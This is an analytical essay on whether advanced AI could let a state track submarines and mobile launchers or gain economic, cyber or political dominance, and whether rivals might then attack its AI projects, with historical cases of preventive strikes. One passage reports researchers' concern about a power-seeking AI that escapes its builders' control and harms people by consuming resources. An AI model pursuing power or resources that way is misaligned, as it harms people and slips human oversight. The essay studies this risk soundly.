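Much of the worry about submarines and mobile launchers assumes that AI will combine readings from thousands of sensors into one accurate picture. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more data and faster computers cannot be relied on to produce that picture. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in a review of the book, published under the same title.

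First, some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst or an AI system needs a theory about which reports to distrust, and that theory has to come from outside the data. Any extra data used to support the theory might also be wrong.

Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires. Many different arrangements of submarines and launchers could have produced the same sensor readings. Adding a sensor rules some of them out, but it also gives the computer more data to reconcile. The amount of computation can grow faster than anyone can add computers, so the calculation could take too long, perhaps a billion years, to be useful for planning a strike.

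Lin admires the book but points out two limits to this result. It applies to the worst possible cases, and most real situations may be easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer with far less work.

Neither limit helps the attacker as much as it might seem to. An approximate answer that wins most battles may still miss a submarine. The defender will also try to create hard cases, and because it knows its own forces far better than the attacker does, it can test tricks against its own simulations. Geist thinks AI may be more useful for deception than for detection. Another review, in Insight Turkey, describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to overload an enemy.

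But approximate answers could help against mobile launchers. If AI narrowed the search to a few small areas, an attacker could cover each with nuclear warheads without knowing exactly where the launchers were. Winter-Levy, who cites Geist's work, says he does not know whether he would go as far as calling the problem computationally impossible.

### How sure are the experts?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree with Fearon about what is likely, but they are more open to surprises. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way to undermine a nuclear deterrent, and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack on the command system might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find the remaining launchers. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards and not connected to networks, which may protect them, but they think AGI might neutralise them anyway.

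Some historical evidence counts against Fearon. Long and Green studied American intelligence during and after the Cold War and found that the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles with considerable success. They conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Winter-Levy accepts that there were periods of such vulnerability, but says that America never came close to being able to carry out a disarming strike.

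Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that new technologies could together make it possible to track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously. Pimpale's argument about cheap interceptors also suggests that new technology could weaken a state's ability to retaliate. But Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a navy can protect its submarines with the same sensors and underwater drones that others use to hunt them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

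A forecast for the next 20 years is only as reliable as its assumptions about how fast AI will advance. AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is a reason to expect better algorithms for interpreting sonar. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could build and place millions of underwater sensors without a rival noticing. Fearon's factual claim therefore looks stronger for capabilities that require a lot of hardware than for those that are mainly software.

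### When leaders believe otherwise

A government that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack even if Fearon is right. Mueller argues that what leaders believe and expect about AGI matters more for stability than how fast it is really coming. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks that if a state believes its rival's AI could soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the "perceived imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though it would be a preventive attack.

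The difficulty of testing a disarming strike restrains the state considering one more than it reassures the potential victim, because the first state needs to be nearly certain that the strike would work, while the victim only needs to suspect that it might. With the numbers in the illustrative rule, a government would attack to save its deterrent once it put the chance of losing it above 17.5%, but no rival would launch a disarming strike with a 17.5% chance of success. Both governments could therefore have the same doubts about the technology, and the one that owned it could decide not to use it while the other decided to attack.

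Leaders might also have little evidence of what a rival had achieved. They would easily notice sensors covering the ocean floor or interceptors filling the sky, but not a better way to analyse satellite images the rival already had. Winter-Levy thinks other states might not know that such a breakthrough had happened. They might also suspect a breakthrough that had not happened, and the rival would struggle to disprove it without revealing what its intelligence services can do.

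This weakens Fearon's reassurance but not the conditional claim. A government that attacks because it wrongly expects to be disarmed is still acting out of fear of being disarmed.

Misunderstanding the nuclear revolution would be more of a problem for the conditional claim as a prediction. Fearon complains that even specialists in defence and foreign policy misunderstand or neglect it. If they do, presidents and party leaders may too, and a leader who thinks economic size still decides who can be conquered might attack to stop a rival's economy from overtaking their own. That attack would contradict the prediction, even though Fearon could call it irrational.

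Besides loss of the deterrent, Brundage's own list of triggers includes an unstoppable offensive cyber capability and a gap in economic growth large enough to transform the balance of power. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out AI race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Someone can hold that expectation without having any view about whether nuclear deterrents would survive.

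### Losing part of a deterrent

A state could also lose only part of its ability to retaliate. China has roughly 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. If a first strike destroyed 90% of them, about 60 would be left.

Specialists disagree about how much it would matter if a state could destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says most academics think it would hardly matter, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. American governments have long taken a different view, known as *damage limitation*, that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. On this view, being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is very valuable, partly because it makes American threats to escalate more believable.

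In Fearon's auction, a partial loss of one state's deterrent lets its rival bid higher. A government might hold firm in a dispute over Taiwan if it expected retaliation to destroy two cities, but back down if it expected to lose twenty. The weaker state would then have to give way on more issues, though it could still deter an invasion. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Leaders who had lost that confidence might act before the rival could locate all their submarines.

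Fearon accepts that AI could improve a rival's chances in a first strike. He doubts that this would lead anyone to plan one, because few leaders would think the gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis or the early days of a war, when each side might fear that the other is about to strike first. An attack made out of that fear would be preemptive and would target missiles and command posts. Losing part of the deterrent is a weaker reason for a preventive attack on data centres in peacetime, because the state still has most of it and has time to make up for the loss.

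### Rebuilding instead of attacking

Fearon expects that a state would repair a weakening deterrent. It could build more warheads, add decoys, move its launchers more often or hide weapons in new places. Lin lists similar responses from the past. When defenders learned to shoot down missiles, attackers put several warheads on each one, and when radar exposed bombers, their crews flew low and jammed the radar.

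The illustrative rule leaves out the option of strengthening the deterrent. Suppose leaders see a 30% chance of losing the deterrent and rate that loss at 80, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 24. An attack with a 50% chance of success halves that to 12 but adds 7 in other losses and risks, for a total of 19. If strengthening the deterrent also halves the expected loss but adds only 2, the total is 14, and attacking is the worse choice. A government should therefore attack for fear of losing its deterrent only if it cannot protect its weapons well enough or soon enough by other means.

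Losing its nuclear deterrent may be the worst loss a state fears from a rival's AI project, but the state can do a good deal to prevent it on its own territory and in its own waters, for example by deploying decoy launchers. It has no similar protection against a rival whose economy is growing ten times as fast. This counts against the idea that fear of disarmament is the most likely reason for an attack.

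However, repairing a deterrent takes time. For Winter-Levy, the danger depends on whether AI gives one state new capabilities faster than others can adapt to them. If it does, deterrents will be vulnerable for periods. He expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the leading state even if its technology improves overnight, but they would also slow the lagging state.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic than Fearon about the long run. It argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time to build a better one, and that a state without advanced AI of its own will not be able to use that time. China, which has a strong AI industry, could probably keep up. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on others. Fearon, however, thinks many countermeasures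 are simple, and Winter-Levy agrees that a state does not need to be at the frontier of technology to use them. If the pessimistic view is right, the states furthest behind in AI, not the leader's closest competitor, have the best reason to fear disarmament.

Fearon concedes that repairs to a deterrent would be expensive and could be dangerous. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces might let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme measures, such as automatic systems that fire unless someone keeps cancelling the order, or a hidden stockpile that a desperate state threatens to detonate on its own soil, perhaps causing a nuclear winter. Horowitz (2026) finds that the less confidence states have in their second strike, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a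 conflict escalate at machine speed.

In the numerical example, if strengthening the deterrent added a 5% chance of accidental nuclear war, that option's total would rise from 14 to 19, the same as for an attack. Such measures would also make a state more dangerous to attack, because a submarine captain or a computer program might decide how to respond if a rival bombed one of its data centres.

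## Why might economic, cyber or political dominance be reason enough?

If Fearon is right, a government with a working nuclear deterrent can tolerate a rival's lead in AI. Proponents of MAIM expect such a government to sabotage the rival's project anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two kinds of dominance, and how far the proponents disagree with Fearon depends on which kind they mean.

They use "superweapon" to mean an AI-enabled breakthrough that gives one state a decisive advantage. Some superweapons would bring *subnuclear dominance*, which lets a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still work. Examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Others would bring a *strategic monopoly*, which upends the nuclear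 balance and leaves rivals at the winner's mercy. Sensors that reveal every submarine would do this, as would a near-perfect missile shield.

Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat of sabotage mainly at bids for a strategic monopoly, which by their definition would deprive rivals of their nuclear deterrent. On a strict reading, they agree with Fearon about what would justify an attack and disagree about how likely it is. But they also write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and they don't limit that claim to cases where the nuclear deterrent is at risk.

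Hendrycks and Khoja's later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), puts more weight on wider dominance. They accept that most military gaps between states are harmful but bearable. They think sole access to superintelligence would be different, because its owner could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. This ability matters more to them than any particular weapon. They add that such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence, so losing the deterrent is one possible result of the lead and only part of the reason to fear it.

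Hendrycks and colleagues are less alarmed by a purely economic lead. They recommend that countries build their own chip factories, and they want rivals to spare data centres that only run consumer services. They do not explain why preventing subnuclear dominance alone would be worth risking nuclear war. An explanation would have to start with what a state would lose.

Rendall and colleagues do give rivals one reason to attack that does not depend on domination: the fear that the leading state will lose control of its AI. They worry most about an AI that is not hostile but harms people as a by-product of some other goal, for instance by consuming resources people need. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. Nuclear weapons cannot deter such a system, and they think people could stop it only before it became superintelligent.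 A threat of sabotage might still make its builders more careful. But an attack would achieve little if a third country, or the attacker itself, then made the same mistake, so a government with this fear has an unusually strong interest in an agreement that covers everyone.

### Falling behind economically

If two economies start out the same size and one grows by 3% a year while AI raises the other's growth to 10%, the second will be about twice as large after a decade. If AI raises its growth to 30%, it will be ten times as large. Nobody knows which growth rate is closer to the truth. In the same 2023 survey, more than half of the researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

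The slower country would lose bargaining power, because the faster country could outspend it on aid, weapons and research, and could do without its trade. It would not necessarily become poorer, since it could buy the faster country's cheap goods and use its medicines. Rendall and colleagues also note that rapid growth might ease international tensions.

Some of this is reversible, because a country that is behind can steal a leading model or train its own on that model's answers, a method called distillation. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the top level keeps out the best-equipped states, and most observers put the leading AI companies at level two or three. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn capital into labour, so a country's economic power would depend on how many AI workers its chips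 can support. A country with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have roughly a tenth of the workers.

No one would believe a threat to start a nuclear war because a rival's output had doubled. The practical responses are economic: building chip factories, restricting exports of materials the rival needs, protecting home industries, or trading with the rival and accepting a smaller share of a larger world economy. These would probably be enough if the gap opened slowly. But if it opened at 30% a year, the rival's economy would double about every two and a half years, while a new chip factory might take several years to build.

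### Losing wars abroad

A nuclear arsenal deters attacks on a state's homeland better than attacks on its allies and outposts. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival and Moscow could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own. They also doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In such wars, the side with the better conventional forces can usually expect to win.

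Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the example of Azerbaijan, which used drones early and well and conquered the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. A state with much better targeting could destroy an opponent's ships and airfields in the first days of a war. It might take a disputed island within weeks, and the loser might never get it back.

How much a nuclear threat would help depends on which country has fallen behind. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so its threats to take nuclear risks there are more credible than Washington's. America would therefore have more to fear over Taiwan if its conventional forces were inferior than China would in the same position. Even so, it would risk losing an ally and its standing in Asia, which would be painful but much less serious than losing its independence.

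Fearon also expects AI to favour defenders. An attacking army must cross ground, where better sensors can find it and more accurate weapons can hit it. A state that is behind could disperse its missiles, keep them moving, and supply its partners with drones and mines. These measures are all cheaper and safer than bombing a nuclear power's data centres, so conventional inferiority looks like a weak reason for an attack unless leaders expect it to weaken them in a more important area.

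### Hacked power grids and silent intruders

A cyberattack could do damage much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers might switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers in the electricity grid. A utility can restore software in days, but replacing transformers can take years. At a water-treatment plant, false sensor readings could hide a dangerous mixture from the operators.

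Nuclear threats are fairly believable against an attack on that scale. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and no one has taken down the American grid. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that the threat works, since a foreign government has little reason to black out the United States unless the two countries are already at war or close to it. AI could also make attacks harder to trace, and a government cannot retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked it.

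Secretly penetrating a rival's networks is harder to deter. A state that spends years reading a rival government's messages does no visible damage, but it learns how much that government will concede in every negotiation. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Fearon sees a mild benefit in this uncertainty, because if neither side can trust its own systems, both may hesitate to start a complicated military operation. The benefit disappears if only one side can find and remove intruders. That side could disable its opponent's command systems while protecting its own, and Fearon accepts that this would greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while.

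The alternatives to attack are mostly domestic measures, such as spare transformers, manual controls, backup communications and faster repair of software flaws. Repairing those flaws is difficult because much infrastructure runs on old programs that operators cannot switch off to update, some of them from companies that no longer exist. Even so, Mazarr recommends this kind of resilience, together with mutual restraint, instead of threats of preventive war. Making its grid hard to break would make a country safer from all attackers, not just the rival whose AI project it might otherwise have wrecked.

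### Turning a country against its government

A ruling party can lose power without losing a war. Patell and Guest use the word *trampling* for the worst case, in which a state uses an overwhelming AI lead to threaten another country's survival. They also mention that powerful AI might enable expertly designed influence operations. Such an operation could send each citizen a different message, leak damaging documents at the right moment, and help the government's opponents organise.

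Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade a whole population to adopt one view. He expects it to increase distrust and division, as social media already have in democracies. That could still threaten a ruling party, because its opponents need to agree only on removing it from power.

But AI also strengthens censors and police. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. A government probably doesn't need the world's best model to monitor its own citizens, so an authoritarian state could fall behind in AI and still become harder to overthrow. Democracies have fewer of these defences, but a democracy can survive its ruling party losing an election.

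Nuclear threats only partly protect a regime. They can deter an invasion, as North Korea's do, but a government facing protests would have to show that a foreign state was behind them and then threaten nuclear war over something that state denied doing. Subversion may take years, but leaders who fell to it could not recover. Of the dominance fears, subversion therefore has the loss (L in the illustrative rule) closest to that of losing the deterrent. It is also among the most speculative, since no one has shown that AI propaganda can bring down a stable government.

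### Keeping the arsenal and losing autonomy

Winter-Levy, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AI, told 80,000 Hours that deterrence does not end coercion or pressure between states. The best argument that dominance is reason enough for an attack starts there. A nuclear threat works only if the other side believes it, and a threat to risk national destruction over a small loss is hard to believe. A patient rival could therefore inflict one small loss after another.

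Suppose a leading state makes twenty demands over ten years, on matters such as a trade rule, a military base, and which companies may run the telephone network. On a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100, each concession is a loss of 2 for the lagging state. If refusing a demand brings more than a 2% risk of nuclear war, the lagging state does better to give in, and the leading state knows this. After twenty concessions, the lagging state has lost 40, though it has not been invaded and its missiles are intact.

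If the state's leaders had foreseen the whole series of demands, they would have accepted a risk of nuclear war of up to 40% to prevent it. Suppose instead that they see a 50% chance of such a series. Under the illustrative rule, an attack with a 50% chance of success prevents an expected loss of 10 and causes a loss of 7, so it is worthwhile, although none of the twenty demands would have justified it alone. If the state is going to fight, the best time is before the demands begin, while the source of the rival's power is still a data centre that the state can destroy.

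The weakness of nuclear threats also helps the attacker. A threat to start a nuclear war over a trade rule is hard to believe, but so is a rival's threat to start one over a damaged data centre, or nearly so, especially if no one died and the attacker denied responsibility. A lagging state might therefore decide that sabotage is less dangerous than years of concessions.

The lagging state in the example is unusually passive. It could refuse an early demand to show that it won't be pushed around, or answer pressure with trade restrictions and cyberattacks of its own. If a demand threatened something vital, the lagging state could raise the risk of nuclear war, as in Fearon's auction. The leading state would also have to want all these concessions enough to keep pressing for them. The argument is strongest when a state has few ways to resist short of nuclear weapons and expects its rival to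 be ambitious and patient.

Patell and Guest explain why it is difficult for the leading state to promise credibly that it won't press its advantage. The penalty for breaking the promise may seem large today but trivial once AI has made the country many times richer. Its leaders may also change, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Promising publicly would not bind them much, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary if the country gained from it. But Patell and Guest also note that an adversary may expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to hold only until then.

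Even a treaty that both sides kept might require the lagging state to give up a lot. Pimpale reasons in the long version of *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) that a leading state whose position improves every year will sign only if the terms beat what it could get by waiting. He expects it to ask for minerals, open markets and perhaps most of the resources of outer space. The claims on space might be easy to concede because they would look abstract, but he thinks they could make the lagging state irrelevant in the long run. He still believes the lagging state should accept, because the terms would be worse later. Some leaders facing this prospect might choose sabotage instead.

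### Copeland's theory of decline and war

Historians and political scientists have long linked such choices to decline. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects to decline and attacks while it is still strong. Its leaders become dangerous when they believe the decline will be both deep, leaving the country far below its rival, and inevitable, so that no reform, alliance or arms programme will stop it.

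Copeland distinguishes military power, economic power and potential power, which is the population, resources and technology that a country could later turn into strength. The most worrying case is a state with the best army but a weaker economic base, because it has little with which to rebuild its military lead once that lead starts to slip. Leaders in this position usually try firmer policies first, which also risk starting a war that nobody planned. When there are several great powers, a state has to be much stronger than each of the others before it dares to attack, because it may end up fighting more than one, but when there are only two, even the weaker may attack.

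AI could produce the beliefs Copeland describes. An intelligence explosion would make the decline deep, and a rival that used its AI to build better AI would make it look inevitable. Copeland's theory would apply if the United States, with the strongest armed forces in the world, saw China pulling ahead in AI. It fits that case at least as well as the one people often imagine, in which China attacks. Pimpale thinks China's larger industrial base would help it in a long race. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Copeland's theory gives less support to that prediction, because Russia would be fighting one or two stronger powers.

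In later books, Copeland applied his theory to trade. A country that depends on foreign goods has reason to keep the peace while it expects to keep buying them, and reason to fight if it expects to be cut off, as Japan's leaders did before they attacked in 1941. Discussing these books, the online magazine Responsible Statecraft concludes that a single trade agreement or military deployment can push countries towards cooperation or conflict. Export controls on AI chips could push a government towards conflict by convincing it that it will never be allowed to catch up.

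However, Copeland's theory only partly supports the view that economic dominance is enough. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who praised the book, said its fundamental argument was about the changing military balance. In Copeland's account, leaders fear economic weakness because they expect it to lead to military weakness, which before 1945 could mean conquest. A nuclear deterrent can protect a militarily weaker state from conquest, at least in its homeland. Copeland also applies his theory to the Cold War, and Rendall and colleagues cite him when they argue that a state might risk nuclear war to avoid falling decisively behind. But neither superpower attacked the other, so the Cold War is better evidence that leaders will run risks to stop a decline than that they will start a war over one.

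### Why a state might live with decline

Most countries are weaker than some other country, and most of them still keep their own governments, laws and armies. Even the Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the decline that ended in its collapse. A government that trusted its nuclear deterrent would weigh the risk of nuclear war from an attack against a future in which it had less influence but still ruled its own country.

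There are also reasons to expect the decline to be slow. Even if an AI system produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, someone would still have to build the factories, and then an army would have to decide how to organise, supply and use the swarm. Fearon thinks these decisions involve so many people with conflicting interests that better ideas would not speed them up much. In the same collection, Mueller expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives. He adds that China might be content to let America lead and then copy what works.

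A small lead may bring little power. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this by imagining that AI advances through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The essay also reports Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view, based on earlier technologies with many uses, that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Pimpale estimated in 2026 that America was about seven months ahead of China.

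Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a small lead could suddenly grow. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, the leading country would complete a decade of AI development in a year. It would then have much better designs than its rival, though it would not yet have many more factories.

Economic and conventional military dominance depend on building things, so the slowness of factories is most reassuring about them. Hacking and propaganda depend mainly on software, and a state could use them within days of finishing a new model, so fears of cyber or political domination are harder to answer by pointing to delay. They are also the dangers a country can do most to counter at home, by protecting its networks and institutions.

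If change is slow, leaders also have reason to wait, as long as the rival's data centres remain vulnerable. Economic or military inferiority alone would justify an attack only if leaders were confident that the decline would be fast and lasting and that their rival would exploit it. Leaders who expected to lose power themselves might attack with much less confidence about these things.

### From a research lead to a disarming strike

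A state that fell far behind might eventually lose its nuclear deterrent, because its rival's economic growth and research could enable a disarming strike. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years after the rival gained a sufficient lead in AI.

His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. Either America or China is well ahead, and its AI systems do nearly all routine office work and most programming. The scenario depends on the leading state using these systems throughout its arms industry, where they make new equipment much cheaper to design and produce, but it doesn't require them to be superintelligent. He assumed that AI would handle tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. That part of his timetable looks cautious, because the best systems of late 2026 already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

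The strike would come without warning in peacetime, when most of the target's weapons would be in known places, with its mobile launchers in their garrisons and many of its submarines in port. Some missiles, perhaps a few dozen, would probably survive, and missile defence would have to stop them. America now has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Pimpale thinks a leading state could afford thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

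Even a very good shield would leave a serious risk. If 36 missiles survived and the shield had a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one got through.

Pimpale's dates do not quite fit together. He says missile defence makes the whole plan viable, but he allows three to five years to build it. A disarming strike after only two years would therefore have to leave almost nothing to intercept, unless the state had started building its missile defence before it gained its lead.

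The forecast also depends on a large fall in costs. Pimpale's shorter article examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and another 21–22% on sales and administration. If AI reduced both to nothing, the companies would still spend 31–51% of what they spend now, mostly on making and launching rockets. To become ten times cheaper, they would also have to cut that remainder by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but a tenfold fall requires AI to transform manufacturing as well.

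Pimpale thinks manufacturing is the main technical uncertainty. Much of what is needed to produce hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors is the unwritten knowledge and practical skill of experienced workers, which AI may struggle to replace. Rocket launches would also limit the pace, and research would slow down whenever it had to wait for physical experiments. He describes his analysis as qualitative because much of the information needed for a proper calculation is secret.

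The target would almost certainly notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, and it would have several years to respond. Pimpale discusses one extreme response, which is to build nuclear bombs that spread as much fallout as possible and that a desperate state could set off on its own soil. He thinks enough of them would be a good deterrent even against a country with a large AI lead, though they would kill many of the owner's own people and turn other countries against it. He expects more conventional responses, such as building extra missiles, to work for a time but eventually fail, because the leading state could counter each new missile for less than it cost to build.

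If he is right, fear of economic dominance and fear of losing the deterrent partly overlap. A government that cared only about its nuclear weapons would still have to worry about its rival's economy and research, because these would decide who won the arms race. Because sabotage of the AI works only early, that government might choose the same data centre and the same moment to attack as a government that feared for its markets or its political system.

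However, an AI lead would enable a disarming strike only after several uncertain steps, while the other losses require fewer. Suppose leaders see a 50% chance that the rival gains a large lead, and a 30% chance that it could then disarm them despite their countermeasures. The chance of losing the deterrent is then 15%, just below the 17.5% at which an attack becomes worthwhile under the illustrative rule. They would attack only if the economic loss they also feared was large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

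## What has moved states to attack, or to hold back, in the past?

The illustrative rule uses invented probabilities, but several governments have had to decide whether to attack a real rival, usually one about to acquire nuclear weapons. Declassified papers from some of those debates show what officials feared and why they usually decided against an attack.

### American debates about the Soviet bomb

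From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in those years, although American leaders were often cryptic about it because it meant striking first.

In April 1950 officials set out four options for President Truman in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret strategy review. The United States could carry on as before, retreat into isolation, go to war soon, or build up its strength quickly. The officials rejected war mainly because they didn't think it would work. They believed that atomic bombing would not make the Kremlin surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive".

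The document expresses both of the fears that now surround AI. The officials expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union could launch a surprise atomic attack that the United States might not survive without much stronger forces. They warned that two large arsenals might be an "incitement to war". They also feared a slower defeat, in which allies drifted towards neutrality and America gave ground "until we discover one day that we have sacrificed positions of vital interest". They recommended the build-up to counter both dangers and to protect the American retaliatory force.

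The same choice came up again under Eisenhower. In 1953 the National Security Council thought the Soviet Union might soon be able to cripple America's industry and its ability to keep fighting. A year later, planners working for the National Security Council (1954) saw no way to stop the growth of the Soviet arsenal except by agreement or large-scale military action, and they ruled out military action. They expected mutual deterrence instead, but warned that a technological breakthrough could upset it by leading Moscow to believe it could destroy the United States without effective retaliation. People now say much the same about AI. The planners proposed protecting America's bombers from an attack that could wipe them out.

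They also expected the Soviet economy to grow considerably faster than the American one, but did not treat that as a reason for war. However, they expected America to still be producing more than twice as much as the Soviet Union in 1959, so this was a mild form of the economic fear. The Soviet army's hold over Europe also meant that a preventive war would have brought far heavier losses than a raid on a few buildings.

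### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States could have raided China's nuclear plants, and the Kennedy administration considered doing so. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs those deliberations from declassified papers. According to one official, Kennedy wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the plants. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly as to be intolerable.

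Officials in Washington had no reason to fear for America's second-strike capability. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who wrote the main studies of the question, pointed out that American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America. Officials worried instead about influence. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) publishes documents in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted pressure on Asian governments to accommodate Beijing, and RAND analysts predicted limits on America's freedom of action. Officials also expected India, and perhaps Japan, to want bombs of their own. One Defense Department office feared for America's future safety, warning that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

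In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on China, from sabotage and blockade to bombing its nuclear plants or using a tactical nuclear weapon on one target, but their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether the pressure led to escalation or a quick Chinese surrender. American diplomats sought that cooperation, and Khrushchev refused.

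Johnson then studied the attack itself and found that bombers would need too many sorties to destroy the plants completely. A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a site but not destroy it. American intelligence also might not know where all the sites were. Even a successful attack would delay China by only perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground. He concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify high military risks or great political damage. Bundy and a colleague objected to a summary of this work because they thought it understated the political consequences. In effect, they were disagreeing about the size of L in the illustrative rule.

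China's first bomb, tested on 16 October 1964, used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant Johnson had thought was unfinished. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou, but there was no such reactor there. A raid on Baotou would have left the source of the bomb's uranium untouched.

Fear of lost influence was therefore enough to make a president plan for an attack on a country that could not hit back at American territory, but he did not carry it out. This is evidence against fear of dominance as a sufficient motive, though bad intelligence, Soviet refusal and an approaching election weaken that evidence because they also discouraged an attack.

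### Moscow and Beijing in 1969

China already had a few nuclear weapons in March 1969, when its soldiers fought Soviet troops over an island in the Ussuri river. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The diplomat suggested that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for years and discredit Mao enough for his opponents to take over.

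The first aim concerned future safety and the second was political. China's small arsenal could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. The question may also have been a bluff to push Beijing into talks, which began in October. Some strategists treat the episode as proof that nuclear superiority wins disputes, but the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) contests this. The Soviet Union did not attack, but this is one of the few times a government is known to have considered bombing a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme.

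### Iraq, Syria and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that France had supplied. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, as saying that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at Al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy but declined because bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback".

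Iran was a harder target, with important facilities at several sites. Israel attacked it in June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran's nuclear work and its missiles threatened Israel's survival. Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran in February 2026, in which data centres were also attacked. Their aims went beyond the nuclear programme, so this war is weaker evidence about any single fear than the raid on Osirak.

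Israel almost certainly had its own nuclear weapons throughout, though it has never confirmed this, and a handful of Iraqi or Iranian bombs would not have removed its ability to retaliate. Begin evidently did not find that ability reassuring. A few bombs could destroy most of a small country, and retaliation would not undo the damage. This fits poorly with Fearon's view that a state with a working deterrent can safely stay calm.

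But nuclear retaliation, the risk that matters most here, was not possible for Iraq, Syria or Iran. In the illustrative rule, if the risk of nuclear war is zero instead of 5%, the threshold for attacking to prevent a loss of 20 falls from 70% to 20%. Israel's choices show that fear for a country's future safety can justify bombing a reactor, but not whether Israel would have bombed one in a country that could respond with a nuclear strike.

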